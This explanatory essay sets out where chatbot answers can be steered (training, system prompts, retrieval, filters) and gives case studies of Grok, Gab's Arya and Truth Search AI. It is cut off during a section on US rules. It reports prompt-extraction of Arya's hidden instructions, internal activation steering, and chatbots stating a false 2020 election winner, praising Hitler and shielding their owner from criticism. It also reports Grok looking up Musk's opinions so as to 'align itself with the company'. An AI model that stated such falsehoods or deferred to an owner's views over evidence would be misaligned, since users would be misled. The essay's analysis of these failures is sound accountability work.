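# How governments and owners steer chatbots, and how to test claims of objectivity

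## How a chatbot's answers can be steered

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Its core is a large language model, which has learned from a vast collection of text to predict which words come next. The company or government running the chatbot adds standing instructions, checks on what reaches the user, and often a search tool. Anyone who controls one of these parts can steer the chatbot, which means deliberately moving its answers toward a worldview or away from a subject. Slant is a measurable political lean in the answers, and it can arise without anyone intending it.

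Steering matters more as people turn to chatbots for facts. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite a six-country survey in which the share of respondents using generative AI weekly rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. Their main use was looking for information. Governments and owners have taken an interest in what chatbots say. Chinese rules require generated content to fit "socialist core values", and Elon Musk promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot. Harwell (2025), in *New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him*, reported that an order President Trump signed in July 2025 calls for AI tools that are "truth-seeking" and "neutral".

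The question of who won the 2020 US presidential election shows where such pressure can act. Joe Biden won by 306 electoral votes to Donald Trump's 232. Trump has insisted ever since that his opponents stole the election, but repeated audits and recounts contradict him. Chatbots have answered the question correctly, answered it wrongly and refused to answer it, for reasons that lie in different parts of the system.

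### Five places where the answer can change

In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of text. Post-training then uses further examples and ratings of answers to turn the model into an assistant with set manners and limits. Once the chatbot is in use, the operator's system prompt goes to the model before each question. This prompt contains standing instructions that users usually do not see. Retrieval may then add web pages or documents for the model to use in its answer. An output filter can block or replace the answer after the model has written it.

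Ball and Hackemann compare interventions by the access, computing power and skill they require. Changing the training data requires the most and has the deepest effect, while changing a running chatbot is quick and requires little but has only a superficial effect.

| Place | Who can act there | Speed and cost | Trace for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | The builder; indirectly, anyone who shapes what is on the public web | Slow and very expensive, since it means training a new model | Almost none, unless the builder publishes the data |
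| Post-training | The builder, or anyone with a copy of the model and enough computing power | Moderate to high cost | No text to read; the lean persists when the system prompt is absent |
| System prompt | Whoever operates the chatbot | Immediate and nearly free | Readable if the operator publishes it or the model repeats it |
| Retrieval | The operator, by choosing sources; publishers, by supplying them | Fast and cheap | The links beside the answer |
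| Output filter | Whoever operates the chatbot | Fast once the filter exists | Stock refusals; answers that appear and then vanish |

Removing Biden's victory from a model's pre-training data would mean stripping it from a very large share of everything written about American politics since. According to Ball and Hackemann, keyword and website filters can remove particular events from a dataset, but removing a viewpoint takes a trained classifier and more skill. A model cannot produce information missing from its pre-training data unless later training or a retrieved document supplies it. An outsider who notices such a gap cannot easily tell whether someone removed the material or it was scarce to begin with.

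Post-training adjusts a model that has already learned facts about the world. In the most common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the builder trains the chatbot to score well by that prediction. Newer methods replace many of the human ratings with written principles, which a company can change with less work. Whoever picks the raters or writes the principles can therefore influence the answers. This can take little data. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which limited additional training shifted a model's ideology. Such changes last, but further training can undo them, and they may be shallow. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a study of alignment training in one model, concludes that the training gave the model a neutral surface but left the partisan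 structure underneath intact.

The system prompt has produced the plainest wrong answer to the election question. In early 2024, WIRED tested Arya, the default chatbot of the far-right social network Gab. In response to prompts designed to reveal its instructions, Arya listed them, including "You believe the 2020 election was rigged." When asked who won, it said Donald Trump had. Arya's list may have been incomplete, and Gab had not disclosed which model it used, so other causes may have contributed. Still, the answer matches the instruction, and Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, defended the result as something people wanted.

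In a larger experiment, reported in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models twelve political personas in turn, each a paragraph of 70 to 250 words in the system prompt, and compared them with a baseline that had no persona. The models answered 70 items from a political quiz ten times under each condition, giving 63,700 answers in all. The persona accounted for about 88% of the variation on economic questions and 93% on social ones, while the choice of model accounted for under 3%. The persona figures are high partly because the researchers chose personas that span the whole political range. The low figure for the choice of model is more informative, because a model that resisted the personas would have raised it. When other researchers kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the test, the choice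 of model explained over 90% of the variation, so the finding is about how far models move when instructed and doesn't settle where they start.

Steering a chatbot without retraining it is also attractive because it is fast. Weissert (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that America.gov, the US government's own chatbot, stopped answering the question of who won the 2020 election while Trump was still speaking at its launch. Retraining the model could not have produced that change so quickly.

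System prompts can also leave the best evidence of steering, because they are written in plain language. When xAI, the maker of Grok, first released its prompts, it and Anthropic were among the few large companies to do so, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. Anthropic has continued to publish its prompts, and *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) cites those for Claude Opus 5. Publication lets outsiders catch changes. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes how users noticed that Grok's prompt had begun telling it to assume that media viewpoints are biased. When prompts are not published, a model's explanation of its own answer is a weak substitute. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a test in which the older GPT-3.5 was told to conceal a political identity.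 The model never mentioned the identity in its reasoning, but the bias remained.

Retrieval changes which sources a model draws on when it answers. In August 2025 Trump's social network, Truth Social, launched a search chatbot, Truth Search AI, which runs on technology from the company Perplexity. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) compared its answers to seven questions, including whether Trump lost in 2020, with those from Perplexity's public site. On Truth Social, Fox News was the most common or only source for every answer. The public site drew on Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and others. The two sets of sources did not overlap, but the answers were mostly similar. A narrow range of sources evidently does not guarantee a different conclusion when the favoured outlets also report that Biden won, though it can still determine which details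 and whose views a reader sees.

Some chatbots have also been blocked from answering the election question. In June 2024 Google's Gemini replied that it was "still learning how to answer this question", and Microsoft's Copilot said it could not respond to the topic. Both companies confirmed to Gilbert (2024, *Google's and Microsoft's AI Chatbots Refuse to Say Who Won*) that they were restricting election queries on purpose. They described restricting queries and redirecting prompts, which suggests a filter similar to an output filter but applied to the question. A filter that acts on the finished answer can be easier to notice. Financial Times journalists, cited by Ball and Hackemann, watched a Chinese model replace a reply critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal.

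### Shifting political lean inside a model

Researchers have also changed political answers by intervening in a model's internal calculations as it writes. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Tam found a pattern in the model's internal activity that separated Republican from Democratic text. Given one random tweet from each party, this pattern would identify which was which about 94% of the time. When asked outright to name the author's party, the model was right for only 64% of tweets, so its internal activity contained more information about party than its answers showed.

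She then strengthened that pattern in one direction or the other while the model completed 150 sentences on contested issues. The model called Medicare for All "more equitable and effective" when pushed left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. It also cited different authorities and invented some of the citations, attributing statements to real politicians that Tam could not trace to anything they had said. Its advice on where to move shifted from Austin and Portland to Oklahoma City and Tulsa, but its advice on cars and home energy did not change. Removing the pattern did not reliably make the model neutral, as some completions still leaned conservative and others liberal.

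Tam studied one small model, but Gurgurov and colleagues obtained similar shifts in several open models, with answers in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. Together the two studies are good evidence that changing a model's political lean is technically easy for anyone who has a copy of it. The studies mainly used contested questions, which a model could plausibly answer in more than one way. Its answer about a settled fact, such as the 2020 result, may be harder to change.

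### Alignment methods in the hands of a censor

Nearly all these techniques come from alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Ball and Hackemann, who describe themselves as alignment researchers, argue that the field is unintentionally building a censor's toolkit. They reason that aligning a model with "human intentions and values", as the field defines its goal, means aligning it with somebody's intentions and values, and that the method doesn't require that person to be benign. Training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from describing a massacre. Better defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's limits, would then also block one way people reach forbidden information.

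The paper responds to two opposing objections. One is that the danger is overstated, because a government that wants to censor AI can simply ban foreign models, and because courts and laws in liberal democracies restrain abuse. The paper replies that such protection depends on a state able and willing to enforce it. It adds that the US constitution would probably stop the government from imposing censorship, but might protect a private owner who manipulates his own chatbot. The other objection is that alignment work should stop altogether and that jailbreaks are a safeguard for freedom. The paper rejects this because unaligned models also do serious harm, and calls for outside audits, disclosure of training methods and a market with many competing models.

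The ban objection is weaker than it first appears, because a ban removes answers, while a domestic chatbot with the right training supplies approved ones. A better reason for doubt is that the paper's cases mostly involve keyword lists, sets of questions to refuse and edited system prompts. These cases show that governments and owners already use alignment tools for political ends, but they are weaker evidence that recent advances in alignment research have made censorship more effective.

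### What can look like steering

The tools are the same whatever the purpose, so an odd or lopsided answer proves little about intent, and much slant can arise without any. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined the published training data of three open model families. Most documents had no political lean, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one, depending on the dataset. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the stances of the models (r = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match), and the link was present in most of the models before any post-training. It is therefore plausible that builders collected what people had written and the models absorbed its balance, though a correlation over eight issues does not prove that the data caused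 the lean.

Ordinary safety limits are deliberate too, so telling them from steering takes judgment. Refusing to give instructions for a bomb does not favour any party. Google's 2024 block is closer to steering, because it deliberately moved answers away from a political subject. But Gilbert found that Gemini would not give the result of any election anywhere, including the first American presidential contest, and Google had announced the restriction. Both facts count against calling the block partisan. A block that covered only the elections an owner had lost would look partisan. Under a strict test proposed by Ball and Hackemann, an intervention is misuse if it violates recognised human rights, such as access to information, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or contest it.

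Chatbots' answers also vary by chance. They usually pick each word with some randomness, so the same question can produce different replies. Careful researchers therefore repeat their questions many times; Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers to every statement they tested. When a question is close to the limit of what a model treats as too political, the model may answer it one time and refuse it the next. Experts gave this as one explanation when America.gov told some users who won in 2020 and refused to tell others on the same day. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reported several other explanations, including stored replies, two different underlying models and hidden instructions. Outsiders could not determine which were correct.

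Users also steer a chatbot's answers through their wording and what they reveal about themselves. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues asked ten models matched questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for models that anyone can download and in 4.2% for closed commercial ones. Telling a model that the user was liberal or conservative moved its answers toward that user's politics, and had far more effect than stating the user's race, gender, age or education. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that Törnberg and Schimmel found a similar effect, with models giving less liberal answers to a conservative user. Two people comparing screenshots may therefore each conclude that an owner has rigged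 the chatbot, when it was only responding to cues they gave it.

### Who does the steering

A party can steer a chatbot from any of four positions. The builder trains the model and can intervene at every stage. The owner controls the chatbot people use, including its system prompt, sources and filters, even when another company built the model. A customer buys access to a model and can set conditions or buy from another company instead. The regulator writes rules that the others must follow in its territory. Ball and Hackemann observe that states usually work through companies in this way, with the force of law.

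One organisation can have several roles. xAI both builds and owns Grok. The US government is a customer when it sets terms for the AI its agencies buy, and an owner when it runs America.gov on models from Google and xAI. Perplexity builds Truth Search AI, and Trump's media company is both the chatbot's owner and Perplexity's customer.

Such arrangements can make it unclear who is responsible for a chatbot's answers. A Perplexity spokesman told Harwell that Truth Social had used a feature to limit its sources, then said only that it probably had, because Perplexity doesn't see or control what developers do with its API, the interface they use to query its models directly. Truth Social's announcement didn't mention any restriction. The narrow range of sources is documented, but the decision to restrict them is still an inference, though a strong one.

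### Three meanings of "objective"

Owners and governments that call a chatbot objective may mean that it is accurate, even-handed or independent. An accurate chatbot gives answers that match the evidence on questions that evidence can settle. An even-handed chatbot treats competing views equally where the evidence does not settle the question. An independent chatbot is free from interference by anyone with a stake in its answers.

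Truth Search AI met the first standard on the 2020 election but failed the last. It told Harwell that nobody had stolen the election, contradicting Donald Trump, whose company owned it. Yet the company had a stake in the answer and controlled the sources, and one accurate answer doesn't guarantee that later ones will be accurate.

In 2024, Gemini treated all elections and candidates alike, and so did not tell users that Biden had won the 2020 election. This was even-handed in a sense, but even-handedness was the wrong standard for the question, because Biden's victory is a fact and Trump's denial of it does not deserve equal weight. Even where the standard does apply, answers need not be bland. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) defines political bias as inconsistency, such as adding caveats only to one side's arguments, and allows that a strong stance need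 not be biased.

Torba told WIRED that Gab's platform was "unbiased and uncensored in that it allows various views to be presented". The platform offered dozens of characters, including left-leaning ones that attacked Gab and its founder, but its default chatbot told users that Trump had won.

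## Grok and its owner's claim to seek the truth

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People use it through its own app and on X, formerly Twitter. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Musk therefore controls the model, the network where many people come across it, and the stream of posts it searches for news. By the end of March 2026, about 117 million people a month were using Grok's features.

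Musk calls Grok "maximally truth-seeking". SpaceX makes this promise most carefully in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), written for investors before the company's first public sale of shares. SpaceX defines truth seeking as the "relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", grounded in evidence, logic and data. It says posts on X give Grok current knowledge and "diverse viewpoints", which it believes allow Grok to deliver "the most objective and relevant insights".

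Elsewhere the phrase has had other meanings. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Musk has said Grok is truth-seeking because it has fewer guardrails than its competitors. In March 2026 an xAI spokesperson called Grok "the only non-woke AI in existence" and said every other major model "has been lobotomized by the woke mind virus", as Miller (2026) reported in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Only the definition in the filing is about accuracy. A model with few limits will say more things, and a non-woke model will say fewer left-wing things, but neither is necessarily right more often.

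### Does correcting a slant lead to the truth?

The argument behind the slogan is that rival chatbots lean left because their makers, and the media they learned from, have distorted them. On this view, xAI removes the distortion, so Grok's answers come closer to the truth.

Chatbots' lean to the left is real. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. In June 2026, the Washington Post put questions from the same study to six newer models, and a reporter scored each answer by the arguments in it. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Google's Gemini gave both sides more than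 90% of the time, so a company can remove most of a lean without adopting the opposite one.

*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, reached a similar result. Researchers gave seven chatbots two quizzes that place people on a political scale, the 62-question Political Compass and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. They asked each question in a fresh chat, collected three answers and entered the most frequent one. When a chatbot declined to choose, they told it up to five times to pick an option. Gemini refused throughout and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused often, but the other mainstream chatbots still came out left of centre, as they had in 2024. Only Grok had moved noticeably since then. The researchers acknowledge that forced choices poorly imitate what people ask chatbots, but their result agrees with those from a panel of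 readers and a newspaper's hand-scored test.

The argument's next step, which treats the lean as an error, is flawed. In the Post's test, OpenAI's model argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support. That answer was one-sided, but the opposite answer would have been no truer. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher on the original study, told the Post that most political questions require people to add their values to the facts. The evidence doesn't settle such questions, so correcting a slant can make an answer fairer to the other side but can't make it true.

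The evidence settles some questions, and on those a correction can make a chatbot less accurate. In July 2025 a user complained that Grok believed that human activity drives climate change, that the police officer Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd, and that right-wing extremists commit more political violence than left-wing ones. According to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), all three claims reflect the scientific or factual consensus. Musk replied with a sigh and a facepalm emoji, and said that tuning Grok away from "woke" answers tipped it too easily into "mechahitler", a name Grok had used for itself days before. Techdirt's Mike Masnick takes this as an admission that Musk regards accuracy as left-wing ideology. That goes further than the remark, since Musk may think the three claims are false. But he treated them as a tuning problem and offered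 no evidence against them.

Correcting even a real error requires a standard that does not come from the owner. SpaceX offers X as part of that standard. Posts on X are recent, but users can write whatever they choose, and xAI itself blamed Grok's worst episode on copying those users too closely. Answers can also be wrong for reasons other than political lean. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the evaluation company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections.

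### February and May 2025: changes blamed on employees

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and let users read its system prompt. About a week later they found a new line in it, telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok duly left such sources out of its answers. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change and said the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. Nolan reports his explanation: an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Musk, he said, "was not involved at any point".

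Both the users who read the instruction and the company documented it. Its wording shows that it was meant to shield two named men, one of them Grok's owner, from criticism. Babuschkin's word is the only evidence of who wrote it and why. Even if his account is right, it is an odd defence, because it means one employee could change what Grok told everyone about Musk without a colleague checking.

In another incident, on 14 May, Grok began replying to posts on X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that white South Africans are victims of an organised extermination. The replies appeared under unrelated questions and continued for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that "directed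 Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against company policy.

This time the evidence for the instruction is the owner's statement, which described it only in those general terms. Gizmodo still called the culprit's identity "a real mystery". Grok's replies support the statement well, though. A model that brings up South Africa when asked about other things is very probably following an instruction, because ordinary bias in training data would appear mainly in answers to questions about South Africa.

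xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on "every prompt change", in the words that IT-Online quotes. It would also stop employees from altering prompts without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI already had a review process and that whoever made the change had got round it.

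The published prompt told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and to hold to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality", according to dacoolaa's *xAI Publishes Grok System Prompts*. This was xAI's own wording, not the work of a rogue employee. Scepticism is reasonable for a truth-seeker, but by singling out mainstream authority and the media, xAI chose whom Grok should doubt.

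That month, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same modification was responsible, so the answer itself is the only evidence available.

### July 2025: distrust of the media, then "MechaHitler"

xAI made the next changes itself. In June, a user on X objected when Grok said that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On 6 or 7 July, xAI added instructions to Grok's prompt to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them.

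Users noticed a difference immediately. When one user asked about electing more Democrats, Grok replied that it "would be detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, and spoke of "needed reforms like Project 2025", the foundation's plan for a conservative government. Quiroz-Gutierrez thought it unclear whether Musk was driving the changes, but the instructions are public and address a complaint he had made publicly a few weeks earlier.

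Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler as an effective leader, making antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the "politically incorrect" line. The company blamed outdated instructions that told Grok to match the tone of the X users it was answering and to be "maximally based", slang the far right uses for defying mainstream opinion. Gizmodo reports that the update behind these remarks was meant to correct what Musk called a "center-left bias".

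Nobody has produced evidence that xAI wanted antisemitic posts, and Musk's complaint about "mechahitler" suggests it didn't. The episode is better evidence about how xAI steered Grok. The company used a sentence or two about attitude to push Grok away from one kind of answer, but a model trained on internet text associates that attitude with many other things.

The New York Times tested how the instructions affected Grok's politics in general, using a method described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API under the different system prompts that xAI had used since May. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social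 issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). The instructions therefore changed Grok's answers substantially but did not give xAI fine control over the direction.

One question in the test was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, it replied that data "suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents". About a week later, it told the user who complained to Musk that right-wing extremists were responsible for more. No new evidence on political violence since 2016 had appeared in between, so Grok's answer would not have changed if it had been based on the evidence.

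The Times also tried a business version of Grok that runs without the editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI, found something similar about the underlying model in a larger 2025 study, *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*. The study placed Grok 4 at 0.655 on a scale from 0 (far right) to 1 (far left), next to Claude Opus 4 at 0.646, though Grok's answers were the most spread out of the four models tested. xAI appears to have trained a fairly ordinary model and then used instructions to change how it answers.

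Musk stated his intent most clearly that same month, after a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for "this idiotic response" and added, "Will fix in the morning." The next day a new version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", meaning that people are having too few children to keep the population steady. Brookings attributes Grok's changes mainly to fine-tuning, a form of post-training. But an overnight change looks more like a new system prompt, and the Times' results with the business version support that reading. Whichever method was used, the change cannot have made Grok more accurate, because the question has no factual answer.

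### Searching for Musk's opinion

xAI released Grok 4 in the same week as the apology, and users found that it sometimes looked up what Musk thought before giving an opinion. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this at his first attempt. As Willison (2025) recounts in *Grok*, he asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. The visible record of its reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas, with the comment that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then answered "Israel".

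Others also found Grok searching for Musk's views. The data scientist Jeremy Howard counted 64 citations in Grok's reply to a question about the conflict, and 54 of them were about Musk, MacRumors reported. According to The Decoder, Grok also looked for Musk's views when asked about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not when asked for the best type of mango.

The case that this behaviour was an accident is stronger than Masnick allows when he calls it a "smoking gun". Grok would repeat its system prompt on request, and Willison found no mention of Musk in it. For controversial subjects, it specified "a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders". His best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its owner and Musk as the owner of xAI, and therefore used Musk's opinion as a clue to its own. Two variations fit this explanation. When Willison asked whom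 "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran a broader search and wrote a long comparison of both sides. Another user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine".

On 15 July xAI gave much the same account. It said the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and so had searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The company also fixed a related fault. Grok had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name.

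The searches are well documented because Grok displayed them, but the intention behind them is unclear, and nobody has found an instruction that would have caused them. Whether or not anyone ordered this, Grok's answers to contested questions at the time depended partly on its owner's opinions, and most users would not have opened the reasoning to find out.

### "Truth-seeking" as a brand in 2026

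In February 2026 the US government's site for its new dietary guidelines invited visitors to "use Grok to get real answers about real food". After Nextgov/FCW reporters asked about this, the site replaced the name with "AI" but kept the link to Grok, according to their article *Trump's nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk's Grok*. The White House said that the link led to the ordinary public version and that people could use any model they liked. Officials did not explain why they had chosen Grok. When the reporters asked Grok, its answer suggested that xAI's "truth-seeking, anti-woke" image suited the health secretary's own criticism of conventional advice. That is plausible, but it is a guess from public material, since Grok had no access to the decision. America.gov has since started using xAI's technology too.

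Later in February Musk announced that a new version, Grok 4.20, was "BASED" and "the only AI that doesn't equivocate when asked if America is on stolen land". In his screenshots Grok answered no, ChatGPT and Claude answered yes, and Gemini said the matter was complex. Miller describes two similar comparisons, in which Grok answered "no" when asked whether Trump is racist and "yes" when asked whether he was right to attack Iran. On Iran, ChatGPT answered no, while Gemini and Claude said the question was too nuanced for a one-word answer.

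Fans chose the screenshots, so they are weak evidence of how Grok usually answers, but Musk's comment on them is stronger evidence of what he wants from it. He praised Grok for not equivocating on a question where people disagree about what "stolen" means and what follows from it. Grok's flat "no" is as much an opinion as ChatGPT's "yes", which was no more even-handed, and only Grok's branding makes its answer seem like the truth.

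In the Post's June test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, yet 40% of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and fewer contained only right-leaning ones. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or from their answers. The Post used the API with its own system prompt, so the results don't reflect any instructions xAI gives Grok on X.

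On transgender rights, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position that matches Musk's public one. The Decoder concludes that someone probably intervened on that topic. This is possible, and with the system prompt excluded, post-training would be the place to look. But the evidence is a pattern in answers to a single question, and no published instruction or company statement supports the conclusion.

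SpaceX describes Grok more cautiously in its filing than in its advertising. Alongside its claims of objectivity, the company warned investors that features of its AI could lead to regulatory scrutiny, lawsuits and a backlash from advertisers, Gizmodo reported.

### The company's defence

xAI has a better record than most of its competitors on one point. It published its prompts when few large companies did, and outsiders used them to catch the instruction of February 2025 and to read those of July. "The system is working as it should", Babuschkin said after the first of these, and he was partly right. A rival could have issued the same instruction in secret, and nobody would have known.

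xAI's openness has gaps. Willison found that its published prompt history did not include the phrase about offending "people who are politically correct", which xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts. He recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically, because updating the page by hand was "clearly not adequate". Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that researchers who found Grok recommending the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 midterm races also noticed extra instructions that they couldn't see. When xAI first promised to publish its prompts, the researcher Renée DiResta wondered whether this would be "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon". Publishing prompts also leaves post-training undisclosed. DiResta asked companies to disclose manual changes to a model's training as well, particularly those that follow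 a news story or an executive's decision.

xAI can also point to quick reversals. It withdrew the February instruction as soon as users complained and stopped the South Africa replies within hours. These count in its favour, but the company reversed the changes that had embarrassed it, and some of them came back. After dropping the "politically incorrect" line because of the Hitler posts, xAI restored a prompt that allowed such answers on 15 July, about a week later.

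Grok has also given many answers that contradict Musk and Trump. In February 2025 it told Fortune, "Yes, Elon Musk amplifies disinformation." That month it also said that both men deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said the company had patched it. Few people would call that patch steering, because any company would have made it whoever the targets were. In November 2025, when users uploaded sample ballots, Grok recommended every Democrat in Virginia and a redistricting measure backed by California's Democratic governor, which annoyed PJ Media (2025), a conservative site. Miller also mentions an early 2025 report from the conservative Manhattan Institute that ranked Grok a close second to Gemini for lack of political bias.

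Such answers show that Grok isn't simply Musk's mouthpiece, but not that he leaves it alone. Several of the changes described here began with an answer that Musk or his followers disliked, so an inconvenient answer may just be one that nobody has changed yet. Evidence that Musk complained about an accurate answer and the company left it unchanged would count in xAI's favour.

### Two chatbots for conservatives

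Grok's maker says it serves everyone. Gab's Arya and Truth Social's search chatbot come from companies with a conservative audience, and Brookings included both in its test. The table's last column gives the Post's results from June 2026.

| Chatbot | Political Compass | Pew quiz | The Post's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Clearly further right than in 2024 | "Establishment liberal", left of centre | 40% of answers only left-leaning |
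| Arya | Most conservative of the seven, on social and economic questions | "Faith and flag conservative", the furthest right | 50% of answers only left-leaning |
| Truth Search AI | Left of centre on both | "Outsider left" | Not in the test |

Arya looks like a success for its owner in the two quizzes. Asked to rate the parties out of 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both 50 or declined. But its answers changed between attempts on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes garbled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". In the Post's test, however, Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one.

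The two results probably differ because the testers accessed the model in different ways. Brookings used the paid version that Gab's customers see. The Post used the API with its own instructions, which may have replaced the ones that make Arya conservative. Brookings attributes Arya's views to fine-tuning, but views trained into the model should have remained when the prompt changed. Gab may also have switched models in the months between the tests, and it did not answer the Post's questions.

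By contrast, Truth Social seems to have changed only the sources that Truth Search AI cites, limiting them to a handful of mostly conservative outlets, and its answers still leaned left. The sources were often irrelevant to the question. When asked about public funding of broadcasters, it cited one article about public broadcasting, two about education, and others about Trump at the United Nations, a congressional committee and the Chinese Communist Party. In such cases the links are little help in tracing the answer, because Perplexity's model presumably produced it without relying on them.

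### Is a declared worldview more honest?

Gab says that Arya "was built with Christian values and conservative principles". A customer who reads that knows roughly what to expect and can allow for it. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that she would like companies to state their values clearly, so that people can tell what kind of product they are using. Gab comes closer to that than xAI does. If perfect neutrality is impossible, as Brookings and many scholars hold, a company that states its values at least avoids promising neutrality.

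But a label of this sort describes values, not facts. A customer who reads "conservative principles" wouldn't learn that the chatbot may name the wrong winner of a presidential election, as Arya did in 2024 under an instruction that Gab had not advertised. The Post's results suggest that the label can also be wrong about the product. Gab has also been inconsistent, since its chief executive called the platform "unbiased" as well.

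Using a chosen list of sources could be an even more honest approach, because readers can check the list against the links. This works only if the company announces the list and the answers depend on those sources. Truth Social did not announce its list, and in Brookings' test the answers mostly didn't depend on the sources.

Brookings objects to chatbots for each political side, arguing that they would divide the public further. Demand for them may also be smaller than their owners hope. In the study behind the Post's questions, people preferred neutral answers even to answers that agreed with their own party.

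A claim of neutrality is at least useful because people can hold a company to it. When users found the line protecting Musk and Trump in February 2025, xAI had to explain itself because it had promised a chatbot that seeks the truth. Gab doesn't claim that Arya is neutral, so it would owe nobody an explanation if Arya went easy on Republicans.

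## US rules that require truthful and neutral AI

xAI had to explain Grok's instructions in February 2025, but no regulator had asked it to. Since then, the US government has tried to make AI companies' promises of truth legally binding. It has begun to write truthfulness and neutrality requirements into its contracts for AI. To protect consumers, it has also proposed treating undisclosed steering as a deceptive business practice.

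### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

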